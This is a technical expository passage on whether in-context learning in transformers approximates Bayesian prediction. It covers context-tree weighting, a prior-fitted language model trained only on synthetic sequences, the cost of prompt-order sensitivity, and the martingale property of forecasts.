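The definition extends to chains of order *k*, in which each symbol depends on the previous *k* symbols. The latent task is then a table with one row for each possible run of *k* symbols. Text stored as bytes has 256 symbols, so a memory of five bytes already needs about 1.1 trillion rows, far more than any document could fill. What a Bayesian can learn from one document therefore depends heavily on how the prior links the rows. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares two priors. One draws every row independently,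 so observing one context gives no information about any other. The other is hierarchical and centres each row on the row for a shorter context, so counts from common short contexts help with rare long ones.

### Text and few-shot prompts

Neither theorem applies to ordinary text. The sentences "the dog bit the man and the cat" and "the man and the dog bit the cat" start with the same word and contain exactly the same pairs of adjacent words, but the man is bitten in the first and helps bite the cat in the second. In most stories, one of these sentences is far more probable than the other. Text also fails the recurrence condition, because a document has one title and one opening, and it ends.

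We can still write the distribution of text as a mixture over latent tasks, but without a symmetry to constrain it, the mixture can be trivial. The latent task could be the entire document, in which case the prior is simply the distribution over documents. There could also be only one latent task, the text-generating process as a whole. Both descriptions fit any data perfectly but explain nothing. More useful latent tasks, such as the concepts of Xie and colleagues, lie between these extremes, but they are modelling assumptions rather than consequences of the data's structure, as they would be if the data were exchangeable.

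The log-loss calculation from the previous section still applies to text, because it does not require exchangeability. If a designer first draws a latent task and then samples ordered data from it, the best predictor is still the posterior predictive. A PFN for ordered data is therefore possible in principle.

A few-shot prompt can contain exchangeable data inside ordered text. In a prompt made of English-French word pairs, the letters of "sea" and the tokens that link it to "mer" have to stay in order. But if a user picks the pairs at random, their order carries no information, so the pairs are exchangeable as blocks. Falck and colleagues note that researchers who study in-context learning usually assume, often without saying so, that the examples are independent draws from one source. Their illustration of exchangeable data is a clinical trial with 100 patients, half of whom receive a new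 headache drug. By design, the order in which the trial records the patients is unrelated to the outcomes, so a forecast shouldn't depend on which missing patient a model fills in first.

Prompts rarely state this, and lists in ordinary text are often ordered, for example by date, alphabet or difficulty. It may therefore be reasonable for a model trained on such text to treat the order of examples as informative. For example, a forecaster who is unsure whether order matters might give probability 1/2 to a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, and 1/2 to a Markov chain whose first flip is fair and whose transition probabilities have uniform priors. The table shows her forecasts after each of two records with the same number of heads.

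| Record so far | Forecast of 1 from the coin | Forecast of 1 from the Markov chain | Posterior probability of the coin | Combined forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

She follows Bayes' rule exactly, and her forecasts still depend on the order of the flips. Falck and colleagues argue that a model whose predictions depend on the order of exchangeable data is not conditioning in any reasonable way. That is right when the model can take exchangeability as given, or when a user needs it to behave as if it could, but it doesn't follow when the model has to infer exchangeability from the prompt. If the flips really come from one coin, though, the posterior probability of the Markov chain eventually shrinks towards zero with more data, and so does the effect of order. An order effect that persisted over hundreds of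 examples would therefore be harder to justify.

### Exact Bayesian prediction for ordered data

The forecaster in the table compared two memory lengths, zero and one. Variable-order Markov sources allow many memory lengths, and the length needed at each step depends on the recent symbols. For example, in a source with the symbols a, b and c, the distribution of the next symbol may depend only on the last symbol if that is b or c, but also on the symbol before it if the last is a. A tree describes this structure. Its leaves are the contexts b, c, aa, ba and ca, each with its own distribution for the next symbol.

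In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024) trained transformers on sequences from random trees of this kind. Each sequence had 1,536 symbols from an alphabet of three. Their program grows each tree from an empty context. At each node it either stops, with probability 0.15, or adds three branches, down to a maximum depth of five. It then draws a random distribution for every leaf. A predictor has to infer both the tree and the distributions from the sequence.

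About 6 × 10²⁵ trees are possible, so nobody could sum over them one by one. Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from the data-compression literature of the 1990s, computes the same sum exactly by working from the longest contexts to the shortest. For a context *s*, let *E*(*s*) be the probability of the symbols that followed *s*, calculated as if *s* were a leaf. The algorithm then computes

*W*(*s*) = *λE*(*s*) + (1 − *λ*) × *W*(a*s*) × *W*(b*s*) × *W*(c*s*),

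where *λ* is the probability of stopping, and a*s*, b*s* and c*s* are the contexts one symbol longer. At the maximum depth, *W*(*s*) equals *E*(*s*). The value for the empty context is the exact probability of the whole sequence under the prior. The recursion works because, for a given tree, the likelihood is a product with one factor per leaf. It needs only 364 contexts, and the ratio of two sequence probabilities gives the posterior predictive for the next symbol.

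Transformers with two or more layers closely matched this exact predictor across the whole context. Adding layers improved them slightly, with little gain beyond four. A one-layer transformer barely outperformed a forecaster that uses only each symbol's overall frequency. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a classical method that mostly relies on one fixed memory length, also performed poorly, so adapting the memory length to the data does improve prediction on this task.

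Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the exact forecast in a form that suits a transformer. It is an average of six forecasts, one for each context length from zero to five, weighted by how credible each length is. The weights depend on how often each context has occurred, but attention by itself supplies only proportions, which is why the order-invariant PFN in the previous section could not tell one head from many. Positional encodings help here. In a transformer that the researchers constructed by hand, the position gives the total number of symbols so far, and multiplying that total by the right proportions recovers each count. The construction can match context-tree weighting exactly, using two more layers than the maximum depth of the tree. This proves that suitable network parameters exist, but training may have found a different solution. Trained networks do contain some attention heads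 that copy recent symbols and others that attend to earlier occurrences of the same context, which is consistent with the construction.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, ran a similar test with binary sequences and trees up to 24 levels deep. Their largest transformer matched context-tree weighting on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, while the LSTMs did better. The exact posterior applies equally well to both lengths, so the failure comes from the networks.

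Their main experiment used a much broader prior. They generated training sequences by running random programs in a small programming language, a method that gives shorter programs more weight. In the limit of unlimited program length and running time, the best predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all computable sources. If a program of *N* bits produces a sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than *N* errors on it and then predicts it perfectly. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their networks with an upper bound on its loss. All the networks did better than the bound, but the bound is too loose to show how close they came to the ideal predictor.

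### Predicting behaviour outside the training family

A model can match an exact predictor on average and still differ from it on contexts that are improbable under the prior. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested predictors on both probable and improbable contexts, using Markov chains with up to 64 symbols. The rows of each chain's transition table are related, so a predictor that knows how they are related learns much faster. They measured how much more loss each predictor had than one that knows the source's parameters.

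In one family, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair of smaller symbols, and the two members of the pair follow separate Markov chains. The program draws a new code linking pairs to symbols for each sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor whose prior is this family has an extra loss of 0.038 bits per symbol, and one that does not model the pairs has 0.124. Two transformers with two layers had 0.143 and 0.134, so they gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040. A smaller network could thus resemble a Bayesian predictor with a simpler prior, while a larger one trained for longer came close to the predictor whose prior generated the data.

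Feder and Urbanke then used the posterior to predict errors on sources from outside the training family. They tested a transformer trained on 64 symbols with a fixed code for the pairs on sequences with shuffled labels. In these sequences, the two members of each pair, as the network had learned to read them, no longer follow separate chains. A Bayesian predictor that is certain they do can't correct the mistake, however long the sequence. In one setting, the researchers calculated from the family and prior that the extra loss should level off at 2.24 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.30 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.31 for the transformer.

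The transformer had therefore learned the false assumption in its prior along with the useful ones. By contrast, the small PFNs of Müller and colleagues stopped approximating the posterior once their data became improbable enough, and did something like copying a nearby label instead. The transformer may have behaved differently because the shuffled sequences still consist of familiar symbols in long runs with familiar statistics, so it can apply the same counting procedure as before. Its predictions matched the exact predictor's less closely early in the sequence. At 32 symbols, the two-layer transformer's loss differed from the exact predictor's by 0.21 bits. With four layers, the gap was 0.06 bits.

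### The Prior-Fitted Language Model

These Markov sources are still far simpler than text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich built a prior over sequences with much longer and more intricate dependence, and trained their Prior-Fitted Language Model, or PFLM, on nothing else. Its latent task is a small random machine that they call a synthetic language. The training program generates a sequence from it as follows:

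1. Draw a directed graph with 8 to 32 nodes, each of which has between two and eight parents where the graph is large enough.
2. Give each node a random equation that computes its next value from its parents' current values. The equation may be linear or polynomial, for example, or a small neural network or decision tree.
3. Set every node to a starting value between −1 and 1.
4. Update the nodes, adding a little noise, and emit one byte.
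5. Repeat the fourth step until the sequence is long enough, then discard the machine.

Each of the first eight nodes contributes one bit of the byte, depending on whether its value is above or below zero. For example, the signs +, −, +, +, −, −, + and − could give 10110010, or byte 178. The remaining nodes never appear in the output, but they influence later bytes and so serve as a hidden memory. Some nodes update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or even less often, which creates dependence over longer distances.

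The program's output is neither exchangeable nor a Markov chain of any fixed short order, but the latent task is still well defined because the program sampled it. Noise gives every byte a positive probability at each step, so the posterior predictive exists for any text, including text the program would almost never generate.

PFLM has about 300 million parameters. Three quarters of its layers process the sequence with a running state that changes at each byte, so the network is sensitive to order by design. It trained on 150 billion synthetic bytes and no natural text. Sequence length grew from about 1,000 bytes at the start of training to about a million at the end. The last stage used 5 billion bytes, or roughly 4,800 full-length sequences.

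Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then ran PFLM, with its weights fixed, on Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its log loss on each byte, averaged over 32 stretches of a million bytes per language. The loss started at 8 bits per byte, which is the loss of a predictor that assigns equal probability to all 256 bytes, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes, depending on the language. These figures don't rank the languages by difficulty, because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three. A loss of 1 bit per byte therefore means 1 bit per character in English but 3 in Chinese.

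The early part of the fall in loss is easy, because byte frequencies alone bring the loss down to around 5 bits and any program that counts bytes can learn them. General-purpose compressors such as gzip also start without knowledge of a language and improve as they process more data, so a comparison with them is more informative than the fall itself. The researchers report this comparison for six other kinds of data, but not for Wikipedia. PPMd, the stronger of the two compressors they use, predicts each byte from counts of which bytes followed the same recent bytes earlier in the data.

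| Data | gzip, bits per byte | PPMd, bits per byte | PFLM, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules, written as strings | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Proteins | 4.44 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| Bacterial DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Piano music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech audio | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

PFLM had the lowest loss on all six, and its loss on source code and speech was about 15% below PPMd's. Its weakest result was on DNA, where a predictor that knows only the four-letter alphabet has a loss of 2 bits per letter and PFLM's loss is just 0.06 bits lower. The comparison favours PFLM in one respect, since PFLM is a large network and gzip and PPMd are small programs that run on any computer. But the network's weights contain no information from source code or speech recordings, so its advantage must come from the synthetic prior and the network's design.

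### Deterministic sequences

The researchers also tested PFLM on four binary sequences that follow exact rules. Random guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol on these sequences. Each symbol of the Rudin–Shapiro sequence depends on the number of adjacent pairs of ones in the binary form of its position. The sequence has no correlations between pairs of symbols at any distance, so simple statistics don't help predict it. After a million symbols, PFLM's loss was 0.04 bits. The nodes that update every second, fourth or eighth step may have helped, because they resemble the digits of a binary counter, but no experiment isolates their effect. The Kolakoski sequence lists the lengths of its own runs of equal symbols, and PFLM's loss on it was 0.13 bits.

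For the sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime, PFLM's loss was 0.28 bits. A predictor that knows only how common primes are near a million would have a loss of 0.37 bits. PFLM seems to have found some structure in the primes, though it may be simple. If the predictor also knows that even numbers above 2 are never prime, its loss falls to about 0.30 bits, and excluding multiples of three as well lowers it to about 0.25 bits, so PFLM's result lies between these two.

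PFLM learned nothing from the binary digits of π, and its loss stayed at 1 bit throughout. A short program can compute the digits, so Solomonoff's predictor would eventually get them all right. But a random graph of at most 32 noisy nodes is very unlikely to compute π, so under PFLM's prior the digits look like coin flips. The exact posterior predictive would presumably fail too, although a network with no ability to learn rules would fail in the same way.

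### Evidence from the Prior-Fitted Language Model

PFLM shows that a network can learn from context in real text, using a prior built by researchers, without exchangeable data or an order-invariant architecture. So two of the differences between PFNs and language models, ordered data and an order-sensitive network, don't prevent this kind of learning. The evidence is a single preprint from October 2026, which other groups have not yet reproduced.

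Natural text also influenced the prior. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich show that samples from one version of it resemble text in several statistics, such as the frequencies of bytes and the dependence between distant ones. But they trained PFLM on another version, which they chose because it transferred well to natural language. This choice can't have conveyed much about any particular language, since even picking the best of a thousand versions would convey at most 10 bits, too little to encode a vocabulary. It could still have favoured noise levels and memory lengths that suit text, so the success on Wikipedia doesn't show that an arbitrary prior over ordered sequences would work.

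PFLM also predicts text less well than ordinary language models, as the researchers acknowledge. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, and PFLM must learn all its English from them. An ordinary language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens, so it starts the prompt with English vocabulary, grammar and many facts, and uses the context mainly to work out which of these are relevant. PFLM's long learning curve is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a language model should improve within a prompt.

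The evidence is weakest on whether PFLM approximates the posterior over random machines. With variable-order Markov sources, researchers can compare a network's predictions with the exact Bayesian answer at every symbol, but nobody can compute that answer for PFLM. Its Wikipedia results are therefore also consistent with the network having learned a flexible method of counting and matching contexts that works well on most structured sequences.

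The training loss doesn't distinguish between them. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied predictors whose expected total log loss is within *η* bits of the exact Bayesian mixture's. Averaged over sources drawn from the prior, such a predictor's extra error is at most of order *η*. For a particular source with prior probability *w*, the bound is of order *η*/*w*, and they prove that it can't be improved in general.

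This is the problem of rare contexts from the previous section. Errors after an opening that is very improbable under the prior barely raise the expected loss, but they ruin the predictions for a source that always starts with that opening. Although Li and Teng assume a countable list of sources and PFLM's prior ranges over a continuum, the same reasoning applies to any opening that the training program would almost never produce. The start of an English encyclopedia article is probably such an opening. PFLM's low loss on Wikipedia is therefore an empirical finding about the network, and the network's predictions there could differ considerably from the posterior predictive of PFLM's prior.

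## Networks that ignore the order of examples and networks that do not

The exact Bayesian forecast from exchangeable examples doesn't depend on their order. PFNs have this property by design, but reordering the examples in a prompt usually changes a language model's forecast. The language model therefore can't match the posterior predictive exactly, and we can measure how large the mismatch is in log loss.

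### Attention over a set of rows

A transformer combines information from different parts of its input with attention. To make a prediction for a query, the network compares the query's vector with a vector for each labelled row, turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average:

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Here *v*ᵢ is a vector computed from row *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Swapping two rows swaps two terms of the sum and leaves the total unchanged. The same is true in every later layer, as long as a row's vector doesn't depend on the row's place in the table.

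Müller and colleagues therefore removed the positional encodings. They also add the vectors for each row's input and label, so that a single token represents the whole row. If inputs and labels were separate tokens without positions, the network could not match labels to inputs. An attention mask determines which tokens can draw on which others. It lets the labelled rows attend to each other and each query attend only to the labelled rows, so one query can't influence the prediction for another. *nanoTabPFN* (2025), a small teaching version of TabPFN, uses the same pattern.

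According to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), row order cannot affect the second version of TabPFN or a related network called TabICL, but column order can, because both networks encode each column's position. In TabPFN's synthetic tables, the columns are randomly chosen nodes of a graph, so their order presumably carries no information and the exact posterior predictive would ignore it. TabPFN can therefore depart from the Bayesian answer because of column order.

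Training on exchangeable data also pushes a network towards ignoring order, because the best possible predictor ignores it. Müller and colleagues compared PFNs with and without built-in invariance to order on Gaussian processes. The advantage of the invariant PFN grew only slowly with the number of examples, so the other PFN must have learned to ignore most of the information about position.

Training alone doesn't make the invariance exact, however. Koch, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replaced TabPFN's transformer with two networks that read the rows in sequence and update a running state. Mamba reads in one direction, and Hydra combines both directions. They trained all three networks on tables from the same prior, but Mamba's and Hydra's predictions still changed with the order of the rows. On 30 real datasets, Hydra's accuracy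 was 3.6% higher than Mamba's on average and within about 1.1% of the transformer's. Averaging predictions over several random row orders made them depend less on the order, but each order requires a separate pass through the network.

### Order-invariant networks that are not Bayesian

A network that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is order-invariant, but it learns nothing from the flips. After 5 heads in 32 flips of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, its expected loss on the next flip is 1 bit, compared with 0.672 bits for the exact forecast. A Bayesian would make the same forecasts as this network only if she was certain from the start that the coin was fair.

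Other invariant networks respond to the data but don't match any prior. Suppose a network forecasts heads with probability 1/2 when heads and tails are level, 1/3 when heads are ahead and 2/3 when tails are ahead. Its forecasts depend only on the two counts, so reordering the context doesn't change them. But it gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1/9, and the sequence heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. Its predictions therefore don't define an exchangeable sequence. No prior over the coin's bias could produce them, because under any such prior, seeing heads never makes heads less likely on the next flip.

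A network that ignores the order of its examples can thus still fail to be Bayesian, because its successive forecasts can be inconsistent with one another. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in TabPFN, which ignores the order of the rows but seems to violate the martingale property, a consistency condition that the next section explains.

### How order enters a language model

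Positional encodings give a language model direct access to order. GPT-3 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token at that position. ALiBi lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Rotary encodings (RoPE) take the vectors that attention compares and rotate each by an angle that depends on its position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. With any of these schemes, moving an example can change its weight.

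The causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, is a second way for order to affect the output. In a simplified network without positional encodings, each layer replaces the number at each position with the average of the numbers that position can attend to. For the record 1, 0, the first position can attend only to the 1 and stays at 1, while the second becomes the average of 1 and 0, which is 1/2. In the next layer, the second position becomes the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4. For the record 0, 1, the first layer gives 0 and 1/2, and the next layer gives 1/4 at the second position. Without the mask, both positions become 1/2 in the first layer for either record, so the output no longer depends on the order.

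*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Tsai and colleagues with showing in 2019 that transformers with causal attention are sensitive to order even without positional encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that language models use this sensitivity. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same text, with different encodings or none, and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token). The model without encodings had a perplexity of 13.10, almost the same as the 13.05 with learned encodings. The model with ALiBi did somewhat better, at 12.51.

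Haviv and colleagues tested whether the first of these models represented position by training small classifiers to predict each token's position from the model's internal vectors. The first layer contained no information about position, but by the middle layers the classifiers did about as well as they did on the model with learned encodings. The model's predictions also depended on token order. When the researchers shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

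The same team trained masked language models, which fill in missing words and have no causal mask. Their perplexity was 147 without positional encodings and 4.06 with learned encodings. This supports the researchers' hypothesis that the positional information comes from the causal mask, perhaps because the mask lets a model infer how many tokens come before each position.

### The cost of using one order

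Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, a preprint they revised in 2026, ask how much log loss a model incurs because its forecasts depend on order. Write *b* for the Bayesian forecast, *q*(*g*) for the network's forecast when the examples are in order *g*, and *q̄* for the average of *q*(*g*) over the possible orders. They prove that

average over *g* of KL(*b* ‖ *q*(*g*)) = KL(*b* ‖ *q̄*) + *J*, with *J* ≥ 0.

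The left side is the expected extra loss from using one randomly chosen order. It equals the extra loss of the order-averaged forecast plus *J*, the gain from averaging. The proof adds and subtracts log *q̄* inside the average, much as the earlier decomposition of the training loss did with log p. *J* is then the expected difference, for outcomes drawn from *b*, between log *q̄* and the average of log *q*(*g*). The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, and *J* can't be negative.

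Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and the network forecasts 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for the other. The average of the two forecasts is 0.7, so it has no extra loss. The individual forecasts have extra losses of 0.031 and 0.041 bits, an average of about 0.036 bits. The table compares this network with two others.

| Forecasts for the two orders | Averaged forecast | Extra loss of the averaged forecast, bits | Gain from averaging, bits | Average extra loss of one order, bits |
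|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |

The last network is order-invariant, but its forecasts are worse than those of the first, which depend on order. For the network in the middle row, both forecasts are too low, so averaging removes only a fifth of the loss, and the order that gives 0.6 does better than the average. Averaging is guaranteed to do at least as well as a typical order, but it can do worse than the best one.

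Chlon and colleagues also prove that a network close to the Bayesian forecast can't be very sensitive to order. For a coin, if the network's loss on one random order exceeds the Bayesian forecast's by 0.01 bits on average, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between its forecasts for two random orders is at most about 0.12.

They conclude that a model can predict nearly as well as a Bayesian even if its forecasts change with the order of exchangeable data. This follows from the mathematics, but it is a claim about average loss. It does not establish the strong claim that a latent task and a stable prior explain the model's behaviour, and they do not say that it does. The decomposition also requires a Bayesian forecast that is independent of order, so it would not apply to a forecaster who is unsure whether the order of the flips carries information, like the one in the previous section.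 Chlon and colleagues similarly average only over orders that leave the task unchanged, which excludes chronological records and the steps of an argument.

### Small transformers with and without encodings

To find the source of order sensitivity, Chlon and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on flips of coins with biases drawn from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which favours biased coins somewhat more than the uniform prior does. The networks differed only in positional encoding, which was absent, learned, sinusoidal, rotary or ALiBi. For records of 20 and 40 flips, the researchers shuffled the flips 500 times and measured the variance of the forecast.

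Without encodings, the variance was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding errors. With encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Even the largest value corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.001, so the networks that could read positions had learned to ignore them almost entirely. This fits the earlier comparison by Müller and colleagues, in which the invariant design had only a modest advantage.

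Chlon and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the failure of exchangeability is a property of the encoding, "not of the architecture". This is right for networks that treat their context as a set, but we can't extend it to language models without repeating the experiment on causal transformers. The networks in the experiment make the forecast from a pooled readout, a summary token that collects information from the whole record, and the researchers state that this design is invariant to order when there is no encoding. The result without encodings therefore follows from the design, as it does for a PFN, and would hold even with random weights. Language models have a causal mask, and the experiments of Haviv and colleagues show that a model with this mask can learn and use order without any encoding. The architecture is also responsible for Mamba's sensitivity to row order.

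In the same experiment, the networks' extra loss compared with the exact Bayesian predictor was about 0.002 bits per flip when averaged over orders of a 200-flip sequence, with or without encodings. In the worst sampled order, it was between 0.005 and 0.010 bits. The researchers attribute the gap to order sensitivity, but this can't explain a gap in the network without encodings, since its gain from averaging is zero at every step. The gap probably mixes order sensitivity with a second effect, because reordering a sequence also changes which flips the network has seen before each prediction. If all the heads come first, for example, the network must predict from long runs of heads, where its errors may be larger.

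### Resetting positions in a trained language model

Chlon and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has a causal mask and rotary encodings. They changed only the position numbers that the model receives, not its weights or the text of each prompt. In one condition, the numbering restarted at each example, so the position numbers still gave the order of tokens within an example but no longer gave the order of the examples. In another, each example started at a random position number.

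The experiments used two tasks with 16 examples per prompt. In the first task, the examples were exchangeable and the model had to predict the next outcome. In the second task, the first example had a special meaning, so its position mattered. The log losses below use natural logarithms.

| Task | Position numbers | Order variance | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable examples | Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
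| Exchangeable examples | Restarting at each example | 0.00024 | 0.636 |
| Exchangeable examples | Random start for each example | 0.0053 | 0.683 |
| First example has a special meaning | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| First example has a special meaning | Restarting at each example | 0.0105 | 0.660 |
| First example has a special meaning | Random start for each example | 0.0202 | 0.379 |

With normal numbering, the order variance on exchangeable examples corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, far more than in the small transformers trained only on coins. Restarting the position numbers cut the variance about 21-fold, so most of the order effect in Qwen depends on them. The remaining 5% of the variance may come from the causal mask. This doesn't show that the mask is unimportant in general, because Qwen had position encodings throughout training, which made positional information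 from the mask largely unnecessary.

The forecasts became much less sensitive to order, but the log loss rose by 0.020. In the decomposition, the gain from averaging shrank, but the loss of the averaged forecast rose by more than the gain fell. One likely reason is that Qwen had not trained on text in which position numbers repeat, so the intervention may have disrupted more than the order of the examples.

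When the first example had a special meaning, restarting the numbers raised the log loss by 0.536, which lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct answer from 0.88 to 0.52. A language model has to handle tasks where the order of examples matters and tasks where it doesn't, and an architecture that ignored order would improve performance on the second kind but harm it on the first. TabPFN doesn't face this trade-off because it is designed for data in which the order of rows carries no information.

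### The gain from averaging on benchmarks

For most real tasks nobody can calculate the Bayesian forecast, but researchers can measure how much averaging over orders improves the log loss on the correct answers. Chlon and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each prompt had eight examples, and they tried 16 random orders per question. Averaging reduced the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212, a small but statistically clear gain of 0.0023. Accuracy changed from 69.9% to 70.1%, which was within the margin of error. The averaged forecast was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of these the model was wrong in all 16 orders.

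Other tasks had larger gains. On multiple-choice questions based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the log loss by 0.048 but left accuracy at about 43%. On questions that came with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, the gain was 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the effect of order grew with the number of passages. How much worse a single order performs therefore depends heavily on the task and the model, and the MMLU figure alone would understate the difference.

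### Prompt order in newer models

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported that reordering a few examples in a prompt could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in 15 newer models, most with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten random orders. They compared the standard deviation of accuracy across orders with the standard deviation across sets.

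Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across example orders and 2.3 points across example sets. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about 6 points. Larger models tended to be less sensitive. For example, in the Qwen2.5 family, the standard deviation across orders fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 points at 7 billion. GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model in the study, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders and 2.0 across sets. If its responses are randomly sampled, though, both figures include variation that would occur even if the prompt stayed the same.

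The best orders were specific to each dataset. When Li and colleagues applied the best order for GSM8K to MATH, a set of harder problems, and the best order for MATH to GSM8K, accuracy was about the same as with a random order. This makes it hard to explain the effect as a simple, general preference for certain positions.

These prompts contained between 8 and 28 examples. If the effect came only from uncertainty about whether the examples are exchangeable, it should fade in longer prompts. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, confirmed earlier findings that it weakens on classification tasks with many examples. On reasoning tasks, where each example includes a worked solution, they report that the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders instead grew with the number of examples. They repeated the measurement with a new sample of examples and got the following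 results, in percentage points.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples (90 for geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

The evidence for growth is weaker than their summary suggests. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true value were 1 point throughout, estimates between about 0.35 and 1.7 would be unsurprising. All but one of the figures for the three Qwen models fall in that range, and the exception, 0.3 points for Qwen3-14B with 32 examples, is just below it. The data do show that the effect of order doesn't reliably disappear with around 100 worked examples and remains large for Llama-3.1-8B.

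Chung and colleagues ordered examples so that the topic changed gradually from one to the next, which improved accuracy by up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task with 64 examples. The improvement also appeared with GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested. They think a smooth progression helps because models learn from worked solutions somewhat as students learn from a course. Unlike an exact Bayesian who knew that the examples were exchangeable, a causal transformer could benefit from a better order, because it can't revise its internal representation of an example after reading later ones.

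## Whether predictions stay consistent when a model extends its own data

A forecaster with a uniform prior on a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip. Her forecast for the second flip will be 2/3 if the first lands heads and 1/3 if tails. She considers the two outcomes equally likely, so the average of her possible next forecasts is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as her current forecast. This is also true after 5 heads in 32 flips, when her forecast is 6/34. It will become 7/35 after heads or 6/35 after tails, and the average of these, weighted by the probabilities she gives heads and tails (6/34 and 28/34), is 6/34.

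Probability theorists call this the martingale property. A model's forecasts have it if, for every context *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, every value *z* and every number of steps *k*,

p(*z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = p(*z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ).

The right side averages over everything the model might generate in between. Researchers can estimate this average with rollouts, which are continuations made by sampling an observation from the model, adding it to the context and repeating. If the property holds, conditioning a model on its own samples doesn't change its forecast on average.

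Suppose a program forecasts heads with probability 0.5 on the first flip, then 0.9 after heads and 0.3 after tails. Its forecasts for the second flip average 0.6 rather than 0.5, so it fails the test. The forecasts don't contradict each other, because they define a valid joint distribution over pairs of flips. But under that distribution the second flip is more likely to land heads than the first, which can't be true of two flips of the same coin.

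A Bayesian whose latent tasks generate independent observations always passes this test because her data are exchangeable. Swapping the next observation with the one *k* steps later leaves the joint probability unchanged, so both have the same distribution given the same context. Her own samples give her no new information about the task, so her posterior after a sample, averaged over the possible samples, equals her posterior before it.

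A forecaster can also satisfy the martingale property without being Bayesian about the coin. Suppose a program moves its forecast of heads a fifth of the way towards each new outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). If its current forecast is *p*, its average next forecast is 0.8*p* + 0.2*p* = *p*, so the property holds exactly. But starting from 0.5, the program forecasts 0.48 after heads then tails, and 0.52 after tails then heads. Its predictions depend on the order of the flips, so no prior over the coin's bias produces them.

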